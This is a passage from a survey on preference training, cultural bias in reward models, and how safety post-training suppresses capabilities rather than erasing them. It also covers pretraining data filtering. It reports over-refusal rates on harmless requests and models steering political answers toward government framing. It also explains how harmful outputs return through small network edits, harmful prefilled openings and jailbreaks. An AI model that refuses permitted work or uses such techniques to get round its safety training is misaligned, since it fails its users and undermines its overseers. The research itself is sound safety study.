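Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, income or instructions. They proved that a reward model trained on comparisons affected by hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers.

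When the Bradley–Terry model fits the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the answer's score, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by win rate. This result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models are more constrained, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which a simple one ranks two answers in the opposite order from every rater.

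Conitzer and colleagues give an example of how much the voting rule can matter. Twenty-three people rank three answers:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and then elects A over B by 12 votes to 11. In head-to-head comparisons, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ranked pairs breaks this cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, A over B, and elects B.

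A reward model fitted to these rankings would score C highest, even though the fewest people put it first. If all three answers started out equally likely, at β = 0.1 the trained model would give C about 62% of the time, B 35% and A 3%. Any other voting rule would also be open to objections. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options solely by how people rank those two.

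The Borda count has some merit as a rule for a public chatbot because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, it favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. Critics reply that this rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that the Borda count can fail to choose an answer that beats every other one head to head.

It is also sensitive to near-duplicates, which language models produce in large numbers. If the two replies to the mourner are joined by a clumsier paraphrase of the religious one, and every rater ranks it just below the original, the secular reply still wins 60% of its comparisons. The original religious reply wins 40% against the secular one and 100% against the paraphrase, an average of 70%, so the reward model now scores it highest even though nobody's opinion of the first two replies has changed.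 Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone must first decide how similar two answers have to be to count as close.

Nash learning from human feedback does not use a single score. It trains a model so that its answers would win at least half of all comparisons against any rival model's. For the 23 rankings above, the ideal model gives B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. But in the 60–40 case, the ideal model gives the secular reply every time. A better voting rule can resolve cycles and stop duplicates from affecting the result, but it does not protect a minority's answer if the model has to treat everyone who sends the same message the same way.

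### More varied raters and more varied answers

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked for some conversations to be about values or controversial issues. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants scored the answers on a sliding scale.

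The models' ranking depended on who scored them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others rated poorly, and all-male groups tended to choose models that suited other people less well. Among Americans, even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others. Better sampling can therefore find a more popular default, but not one that most people would choose. PRISM's participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers, disproportionately white, Western and educated, so disagreement among the world's users is probably greater.

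Varied raters are of little use if they see only similar answers. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among several answers to everyday requests. The answers differed along two dimensions from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from concern with security ("survival") to concern with personal autonomy ("self-expression"). In every country, people's choices covered a wide range. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of the participants' scores.

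Developers usually sample a model several times to produce the answers that raters compare. In sets of four answers sampled this way, Zhang and colleagues found a traditional answer 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time, so a rater who preferred such an answer usually could not choose one. When the researchers instead asked one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%, so the models could evidently express these values but seldom did so by default.

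The researchers then tried to train models towards each of the four kinds of values, using PRISM's questions. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, beat the versions without fine-tuning only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied answers from a single model won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. A GPT-4o judge both chose the preferred answers for training and evaluated the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make a preference learnable but doesn't show whether people would like the outcome.

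The team used the same technique to build the Community Alignment dataset and paid raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Share not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 0% |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 66% |

At least ten people rated each of 2,582 Community Alignment prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same prompt. The raters came from the same five countries as the survey, none of which is in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia.

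### Uneven effects across countries and dialects

Ryan and colleagues compared models before and after post-training to find out who benefited. In one test, models read transcripts of a game in which a player describes a secret word without using certain obvious clues, and then had to guess the word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Base models guessed correctly about 5% to 8% of the time in all three dialects. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. Across the models, the largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17. Most of that increase came from supervised fine-tuning, and preference training added comparatively little.

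Some side effects of fine-tuning were good. The model Tülu 2 was intended as an English assistant, but about 13% of its fine-tuning examples were in other languages. Its reading comprehension was better after fine-tuning in all nine languages tested.

Post-training also changed whose opinions the models' answers resembled. On 245 survey questions, every base model's answers agreed more with Nigerians' than with Americans', and the reverse was true of every post-trained model. Llama 2's agreement was 2.5 points higher with Nigerians before post-training and 3.5 points higher with Americans afterward.

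A reward model's bias does not always carry over to the language model trained with it. Ryan and colleagues used a reward model called Starling to score answers to 554 questions such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely matched Americans' ratings of them in Gallup polls. Yet the language model trained with Starling kept a ranking close to its base model's, so the pretraining corpus influenced these answers more than the raters did. This is probably because the training prompts included few questions of this kind.

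### Survey measures of a model's culture

Results about a model's opinions depend on the model giving stable answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five leading models by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes do not affect a question's meaning, but they often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human survey.

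They also re-examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. The model showed a clear order of preference when it had to choose between lives in two countries, but when the researchers added a neutral option, it chose that every time. They also could not get models to answer like people from a named country. Even with an optimized prompt, the models' answers were on average 1.9 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from one another.

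An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), had more favourable results. It put 8,000 questions to several models and found their answers relatively consistent across paraphrases, question formats and four languages. The answers were less consistent on controversial subjects such as euthanasia, on which cultures are also most likely to differ.

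Studies from 2026 suggest that the broad pattern is real but that models' precise positions are unreliable. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave twelve models ten standard survey questions in 30 wordings. For 42% of the combinations of model and question, the noise from rewording and random sampling exceeded the differences between models. Changing the tone of the prompt could move a model as far on a map of world values as the distance between countries. Yet all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map fell in its self-expression half, including four from Chinese developers. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, had twenty models choose between two reasonable courses of action in many situations. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale as roles, topics and languages changed, but the order of the models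 stayed largely the same. It is therefore safer to claim that one model is more secular than another than to claim that a model shares the values of a particular country, such as Sweden.

A model's survey answers may be consistent and still be a poor guide to its behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' self-reports predicted a model's behaviour better than its own did. Zhang and colleagues took the safer approach of observing how models handle ordinary requests, but their GPT-4o judge matched the correct labels only 80% to 91% of the time. Ryan and colleagues' dialect result also holds up well against Khan and colleagues' objection, because it measures success at a task. Ryan and colleagues' finding about opinions is weaker, because it rests on multiple-choice questions and shifts of a few points.

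### Separate models for groups

If one score cannot represent two groups, a developer could fit a separate reward model to each. Suppose 95% of religious raters prefer the religious reply. A reward model trained only on their choices would score that reply about 2.9 (ln 19) higher than the alternative, and a language model trained against that score would nearly always give it. A second model would serve secular users. This approach requires records of which rater made which choice. PRISM and Community Alignment include these records, but HH does not.

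Training a separate model for each group also requires knowing which group a user belongs to, and nationality is a poor guide. Zhang and colleagues found people with every combination of the two kinds of values in all five countries, so a single model for India or France would reproduce the 60–40 problem within that country. Smaller groups match their members' preferences more closely but supply fewer ratings, and in PRISM even samples of 100 people gave unstable rankings of the leading models.

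Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range indicates that raters disagreed or were following different instructions. When they applied the method to the HH data and marked down answers with uncertain scores, the reward model favoured far fewer of the answers that jailbreaks had produced. Those answers had uncertain scores because raters looking for helpfulness and raters looking for harmlessness had judged them differently. The method can detect such disagreement, but it does not determine who should get which answer. Marking down uncertain scores works well for safety, but it could also lead the model to favour a vaguer reply over both the religious and the secular one.

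### Rules chosen by the public

Another approach is to ask people about rules instead of individual answers. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues worked with Anthropic to fine-tune a model on principles from the public. According to *C3AI* (2025), members of the public submitted statements about how AI should behave and voted on them. The researchers then selected statements by their votes and rewrote them as principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model did at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, but objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule.

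The selection method partly addresses that objection. According to *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a statement had to reach a threshold of agreement within the opinion groups that the researchers identified, so a large group could not simply outvote a small one. But this threshold would also exclude rules on which the groups disagree. The constitution would then have no rule on whether to comfort a mourner with religion, and the answer would depend on the model's existing tendencies and on how the judging model interpreted the remaining principles.

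OpenAI has consulted the public about the Model Spec, a set of rules it had already written. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

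The 80% figure does not show that the public endorses the Model Spec. Participants never read the document, OpenAI selected the prompts, and the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. It adopted some of the changes the results suggested and postponed or rejected others after an internal review that also considered safety policy and practical constraints. The survey gave the public some influence over the wording of the rules, but OpenAI made the final decisions and did not check the final proposals with participants.

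*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that countries building national models keep disagreements on record by writing constitutions with public participation, revising them regularly, and marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. In the paper's computer simulation, the process still worked when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that 75% of the deliberating body's members meant well. The paper does not report training a language model on such a constitution. A developer who used one would know that the religious and secular replies were contested, but would still have to decide whether to give one by default, offer both, or ask the user.

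## What preference training leaves inside the network

The mathematics of preference training describes only a model's outputs, so it cannot show whether training erased or suppressed an answer that became rarer. Researchers investigate this by comparing a network's internal states before and after training. Most results so far point to suppression, though nearly all come from small models.

### Toxic language in GPT-2

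Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) published one of the first detailed comparisons of a model before and after preference training, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small early model, to prefer clean continuations of Wikipedia sentences to abusive ones. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke extreme abuse, the model's score on an automatic toxicity measure fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

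Before applying DPO, Lee and colleagues had located parts of the network that produce abuse. Each layer contains thousands of small units. When a unit detects a particular pattern in the network's internal state, it adds a fixed vector that makes certain words more likely. In GPT-2, some units make swear words and insults more likely. DPO barely changed these units or any other parameter. But many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the internal state away from the patterns that trigger the toxic units. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the capability without removing it.

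For the prompt "You are such a piece of", for example, the original model ranked a swear word as the most likely next word and "work" second. After DPO, "work" was first and the swear word third. To test their explanation, the researchers made a small edit to the trained network, and the toxicity score went back up to 0.458 with no loss of fluency.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the changes small and spread them widely. Under that penalty, training can reduce toxicity through many slight adjustments while leaving most of what pretraining produced in place. They did not test this.

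The earlier explanation of how DPO reduces toxicity was incomplete. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that lower activation of toxic units accounts for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction, depending on the model. Most of it must come from changes elsewhere in the network. This doesn't show that DPO erased anything, and the small edit that restored GPT-2's abusive output is still good evidence that it didn't.

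### Why training acts mainly on the opening words

Safety training also changes the start of an answer more than the rest. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, token by token, on harmful requests. The KL divergence between the two versions was about 1.8 at the start of the answer and fell to about 0.5 within twenty tokens. Researchers call this pattern *shallow alignment*. A shallowly aligned model usually begins with a refusal, but if a harmful answer is already under way, it continues much as the base model would.

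Young explains the pattern by how much each token can still affect the harm done by the finished answer. Suppose a model's reply to a harmful request begins with "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time. Replies that begin with "Sorry" are harmful 5% of the time, and those that begin with "Sure" 95% of the time. Before the first token, the expected harm is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.41. After the first token, it is either 0.05 or 0.95, and each later token can change it again until the answer is complete.

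This running estimate is a martingale, meaning that its possible next values, weighted by their probabilities, always average out to its current value. Each token brings a surprise, which is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the surprises average zero. The harm of the finished answer is the starting estimate plus all the surprises.

Training lowers expected harm by changing the probabilities of tokens. To find out how strongly it acts on the token at position t, one multiplies the harm by the token's *score*, which is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that token more probable, and takes the average. Because the harm is a sum of surprises, this can be done one surprise at a time:

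- Surprises before position t are already fixed when the model chooses the token. The score averages zero over the possible tokens, so these terms vanish.
- Surprises after position t average zero whichever token the model chooses, so these terms vanish too.
- Only the surprise at position t remains.

If hₜ is the expected harm after token t and sₜ is the token's score, then

gradient at position t = average of Cov(hₜ, sₜ)

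The covariance measures how much the two quantities rise and fall together. If there are only two possible tokens, and the parameter is the log-odds of the one with probability p, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in expected harm between them. For "Sure" and "Sorry" this gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.216. Now suppose that after "Sure" the model chooses between "here" and "I", and that the answer will be harmful 95% of the time in either case. The difference in expected harm is zero, so the gradient is zero for any value of p.

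Young defines the *harm horizon* as the point after which no token can change the harm, and proves that tokens beyond it receive no training signal. A token that can change the harm only a little receives a weak signal, because the signal's size is limited by the square root of the token's *harm information*, the average squared surprise. In the example, the first token accounts for about 80% of the variation in harm, so it receives most of the training pressure.

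If the reward depends only on an answer's opening, training to the optimum multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same opening by the same factor, so their probabilities relative to one another don't change. Longer training or better optimization therefore cannot supply the missing signal about the rest of the answer.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion about supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It shows that, under certain conditions, the first training step leaves the predictions late in an answer close to the base model's, and later steps then change them little.

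### What the proof assumes

Young treats harm as a fixed and known property of the finished text, but developers have to train against a reward model, which makes mistakes. The analysis also covers only a single prompt and reply, so it does not describe a conversation in which the model helps in one turn and refuses in the next.

The simplest form of the theory also treats each position in the answer as if it had its own parameters. Real networks use the same parameters at every position, so training that changes the first token also shifts later ones. Young shows that these shifts beyond the horizon are unrelated to harm. A post-trained model can therefore differ from its base model late in an answer without being any safer there.

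The conclusion depends most on whether a response's harmfulness becomes certain early. This is plausible for a model that either refuses or complies in full, but less so for one trained to give safe partial answers. A reply about an unstable compound, for example, can stay general for three paragraphs and then turn into a procedure. Its harmfulness stays uncertain for longer, so the same theorem predicts a training signal at later tokens. Young writes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, but the proof supports this only where the harm horizon is short.

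*ShallowDefend* (2026), an experiment in which the decision comes later, fits this reading. The model assesses the conversation, commits to a decision, and then replies. The changes from training were spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision, and faded afterwards.

### Extending safety training to the rest of the answer

As a remedy, Young adds a second penalty to the training objective. When the model is partway through a harmful answer during training, it is penalized at every position where it fails to turn back with a word such as "Sorry". The penalty has strength μ at the first position and is multiplied by γ with each token. Beyond the harm horizon, the best response to this penalty raises the log-odds of turning back at position t by exactly μγᵗ⁻¹.

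Suppose the base model would turn back 1% of the time, and μ is 5. If γ is 1, the penalty never shrinks and the trained model turns back 60% of the time at every position. If γ is 0.95, it turns back only 1.5% of the time at the fiftieth token. But keeping γ at 1 means the model must differ from its base model throughout the answer, and the total KL divergence grows with the answer's length. Young expects the model to lose some fluency or knowledge as a result. Turning back halfway may also be worse for the user than finishing with proper context.

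This remedy extends suppression further into the answer, but a harmful continuation remains possible.

Bach and colleagues looked for tokens that the base model still rated more highly than the post-trained model did in harmful contexts. The most frequent were punctuation, line breaks and common words, which suggests that safety training shifts a model's general style and that this shift is incomplete late in an answer. When they penalized such tokens as Llama 3.1 8B wrote, the rate at which it continued a harmful opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on most tests of general ability moved by about a point or less, though the score on one test related to toxic language fell from 53.3 to 48.6.

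The team then built the penalty into training. For the older Llama 2 7B, this cut the success rate of harmful openings from 23.0% to 0.5% and of automatically optimized attack texts from 51.0% to 0.4%. An earlier method that adds examples to the safety training data had already cut these rates to 0.8% and 1.6%. Developers can therefore greatly reduce the weakness of shallow alignment in more than one way.

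*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also found effects deep in the answer. It compared a staged training method with a baseline, measuring how much each lowered the probability of tokens in unsafe answers. Between the twentieth and hundredth tokens, the average reduction in log-probability was 3.3 with the baseline and 9.0 with the staged method. In natural logarithms, these reductions make a typical token about 27 times and about 8,000 times less likely, respectively. Even the baseline therefore had some effect long after the opening.

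*SAVeR²* (2026) reports that a reasoning model differs greatly from its base model throughout answers to safety prompts, but only slightly on general prompts. This is weaker evidence, because Young's analysis shows that a difference late in an answer may be unrelated to harm. Bach and colleagues used a better test, checking whether the model corrects course after an answer has begun badly.

### Partisan structure behind a neutral tone

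Political slant is harder to locate than refusal because it can run through a whole answer. Under Young's theory, training could act on all of it. Tam compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training and found that a neutral tone had replaced a partisan one. Tam also examined what had happened inside the network.

In earlier work, Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the post-trained model's internal states that separates the two parties. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, a score along this direction ranks them correctly about 93.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is direct evidence that post-training left information about partisanship in place.

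Tam then scored both versions of the model on the 84 unfinished sentences. The base model's scores ran from −0.500 to 1.253 and the post-trained model's from −0.011 to 0.388, a range less than a quarter as wide. The base model's lowest and highest scores came from sentences about political organizations. It completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the conservative think tank's own voice, and continued "The ACLU fights for" with a sentence about what "we" do. The post-trained model described both organizations from the outside.

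This narrowing is hard to interpret because the direction came from the post-trained model, and Tam warns that the base model's scores along it may not measure partisanship at all. Some of the change may also reflect a more uniform style. Tam broke the internal states down into recurring patterns, or features, and found that one corresponding to formal, itemized prose contributed most to the post-trained model's score on 83 of the 84 prompts.

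Five other features corresponded to recognizable partisan talking points, such as attacks on President Biden or progressive advocacy on abortion and guns. Across the 84 prompts, they were occasionally active in the base model but never in the post-trained model. When Tam artificially strengthened two of them, the base model's text became partisan, while the post-trained model's text stayed balanced.

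Tam concludes that post-training cut the connection between the model's partisan structure and its output, but "cut" is probably too strong. In Tam's earlier experiments, intervening along the whole partisan direction made the same post-trained model reverse its stance on some questions and invent political authorities. The connection seems to be weak for individual talking points but still usable for the direction as a whole.

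The study covers one small model trained with DPO. RLHF may change a network differently, so Tam's results are limited evidence about RLHF's effects. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because the developers do not release the models' parameters.

### Detecting a topic and choosing a response

A common way to look for traces of knowledge is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts something about the text from a model's internal state. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, showed that a probe can easily appear to succeed. Frank trained probes on nine open-weight models from five developers. The probes were trained to distinguish 24 questions that are politically sensitive in China, on subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang, from 24 matched questions on other subjects. They were 100% accurate at every layer tested in every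 model.

Probes that separated food from technology were also 100% accurate. Frank then assigned the labels "sensitive" and "not sensitive" at random, so that there was nothing to detect, and the probes still reached 100% from the early layers onwards. This happens because an internal state in Qwen3-8B, one of Alibaba's models, consists of 4,096 numbers, and with that many dimensions a flat boundary can nearly always separate 48 points into two groups, however they are labelled. Perfect accuracy on the training examples therefore doesn't show what a model represents.

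A more demanding test is to train the probe on five political topics and try it on a sixth. In the eight models tested this way, accuracy at the best layer was between 93.8% and 100%. With random labels, accuracy was about 50% in a similar test on unseen questions. Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results, and average accuracy over a range of middle layers fixed in advance was as low as 79% for one model. Still, the models seem to represent political sensitivity as a general category, though this doesn't show that they also contain the answers to the sensitive questions.

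Frank calls this recognition *detection* and distinguishes it from *routing*, the learned link between a detected topic and a way of responding. A model may route a question about Tiananmen to a factual answer, a refusal or an officially approved account. Yi-1.5-9B detected political content as well as the others but never refused an English question and rarely refused a Chinese one. GLM-Z1-9B clearly had the facts, because it answered all 32 English questions accurately and in detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but it refused some questions on the same subject in Chinese. This is the plainest evidence of suppression in the study, and it can be seen from the model's answers without examining the network.

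Frank also removed the political signal inside four models to see how they would answer. Three never substituted a wrong event, which Frank takes as a sign that post-training had left their knowledge intact. But the improvement was small. In a sample of 32 answers from these models, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 and evasive ones fell from six to four.

The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but made things up. It substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen, and Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign, a political episode in 1950s China. Frank classed 72% of its answers as invented and only 1% as accurate. Frank's explanation is that this model's signal for political sensitivity is entangled with its facts about the events, so the intervention disturbed both. That may be right, but the experiment does not show that the correct facts were available. As this result shows, attempts to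 lift the political restrictions on Chinese models can end refusals without making the models truthful.

A follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), found similar routing in refusals of harmful requests. In three small models, a few components in the middle of the network triggered the refusal, and later ones strengthened it. The triggering component in Qwen3-8B contributed less than 1% of the output by a standard measure, so an analysis of only the largest contributions would miss it.

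### Fewer refusals and more steering

The form of suppression can also change between versions of a model. Frank asked four Qwen models 16 sensitive questions in Chinese and had a Google model rate how closely each answer followed the Chinese government's framing, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda).

| Model | Release | Refusals | Steering score of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6.2% | 4.33 |
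| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

Refusals fell from 25% to zero between the last two generations, while ratings for steering rose to the top of the scale. The models' answers to comparable questions about Western events, such as the 1970 Kent State shootings, were rated neutral. A test that counted only refusals would rate the newest models as the most open.

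The numbers are too small to establish a trend. With 16 questions, 25% is four refusals and 6.2% is one, and refusals had risen before they fell. Two of the answers from Qwen3.5-9B were short scripted replies that the rating model also rated as close to refusals. The steering scores were already near the maximum in 2025, and automated raters tend to overestimate political framing. In another part of the study, the same Google model labeled 43 answers evasive, and a human rater agreed on only 14. The high steering scores are better supported than the small increase, because human reviewers also found government framing in 94% of the Chinese answers from Qwen2.5-7B.

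### How much depends on the training method

If post-training mostly changes routing, different methods might change it in different ways. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) describes training three base models to refuse harmful requests using three methods. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the second added written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful, and the third was ORPO, a preference method that, like DPO, learns from chosen and rejected answers.

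The team then tested each model on 2,000 jailbreaks and 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Each cell in the table gives the share of jailbreaks that succeeded, then the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
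| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

All three models resisted jailbreaks best after ORPO training, but they also refused about a third of the harmless requests. Adding reasoning to fine-tuning reduced needless refusals in every model but did much less against jailbreaks. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so its training set differed from that of the other two methods, and some of its advantage may come from the data.

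Young's analysis follows the tokens of an answer, while Nguyen and colleagues looked at the layers of the network. In all three models, ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO produced internal refusal signals that resembled each other more than either resembled the signal from fine-tuning with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, fine-tuning with reasoning made the signal build gradually through the layers, whereas the other methods made it peak in the middle. The choice of method therefore affects how a model computes a refusal as well as how often it refuses.

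In nearly every case, signals in the earliest layers already affected refusal. The researchers take this as a sign that the concept of harmfulness comes from pretraining. This interpretation fits Frank's view that post-training mainly teaches a model how to respond to something it can already detect.

No method gave refusals that were at once spread across many components, easy to correct with small edits, and separate enough from other abilities to adjust without damaging them. These results come from models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, and the experiments did not include reinforcement learning. Some measurements were also unstable. Between two runs of the same Gemma model, responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. Above all, the experiments measured refusal, so they cannot show whether any method removed the knowledge behind a harmful answer.

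*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, concludes that the evidence is compatible with shallow alignment in selected models but does not show that post-training affects only style or leaves all of a model's core reasoning unchanged. Localized refusal components do not prove that safety training merely adds a filter and leaves the rest of the network as it was. Even robust refusals offer limited protection in an open-weight model, because later fine-tuning can undo safety training. This is one reason some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training corpus, hoping its absence will last longer.

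## Filtering the training text before the model learns it

Data filtering removes chosen documents or tokens from the corpus before pretraining. If a model never learned how to make a virus more infectious, a jailbreak or later fine-tuning cannot recover that knowledge, so filtering can come closer to erasure than preference training does. Its success depends on how well software identifies the unwanted text and whether the unwanted output requires particular facts. In experiments so far, filtering has worked much better on specialist knowledge than on abusive language or hacking.

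### How a filter sorts a corpus

A large corpus can contain billions of documents. One person spending ten seconds on each of 10 billion would need nearly 14,000 years of full-time work. Developers therefore use software for most of the sorting, while people define what is unwanted, label examples and check samples.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline for removing text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. A language model first drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched the corpus for those terms, which takes little computing. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in without further checks. The rest could go to a classifier, which the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents and which rejected anything that scored above a threshold. The pipeline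 includes a classifier because word lists ignore context. For example, a notice telling people to cover their coughs may mention pathogens without helping anyone build a weapon. The whole run took a day and a half on 80 processors, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

People can then read samples of the text the software flagged, as Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did in an experiment at Anthropic, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*.

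Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when it filters billions of documents. Suppose 0.1% of 10 billion documents are unwanted, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would miss 500,000 unwanted documents and wrongly flag about 100 million others.

| | Unwanted documents | Other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 9.5 million | 99.9 million |
| Kept | 0.5 million | 9.89 billion |

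The filter leaves 500,000 unwanted documents in the corpus and removes about 100 million good ones. Less than 9% of the documents it removes are unwanted, because good documents outnumber unwanted ones by 999 to 1 and the filter wrongly removes 1% of the good ones. A developer might not notice this when testing the same classifier on equal numbers of both kinds, since 99% of the documents it flagged would be unwanted.

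A second check would delete fewer good documents but leave more unwanted ones in the corpus. If another classifier with the same error rates examined the 109 million flagged documents, and the pipeline deleted only those both had flagged, the loss of good documents would fall to about 1 million. The number of unwanted documents left in the corpus would rise to 975,000. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both tend to misclassify the same confusing pages, so the second check would save fewer good documents.

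The harmful documents that a filter misses matter because a model can learn from a small amount of text. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of the English documents OpenAI trained it on. Wrongly removing 100 million good documents matters too, although they are only 1% of the corpus. A filter for weapons biology would mostly misjudge texts on neighbouring subjects such as vaccines and food poisoning, so the model would lose knowledge that doctors and students need.

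### What filtered models no longer know

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the unfiltered corpus. For another, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the word list flagged, about 8% of the corpus, because they preferred losing good documents to missing bad ones. For a third, they used the classifier only in the last part of pretraining, where it kept about half of the flagged documents.

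To measure the effect, the team used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, when random guessing should give 25%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

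Chen and colleagues got a weaker effect when they filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They pretrained pairs of models, one on a filtered corpus and the other on an unfiltered corpus of the same size. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The 33% reduction they report is in the lead over random guessing, which shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on prose, code and ordinary science did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model had little knowledge of weapons to begin with, which limited the effect the experiment could show, but filtering still left two-thirds of the lead in place.

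The same experiment shows how hard it is to choose a classifier. Chen and colleagues compared six methods on test documents written by language models. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content. Running it on a whole corpus would have cost too much, so they tried using it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. Models trained after this two-step filtering did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered text. The team suspects the reason is that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

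Several large developers, including OpenAI and Meta, have mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the results.

### Retraining a filtered model

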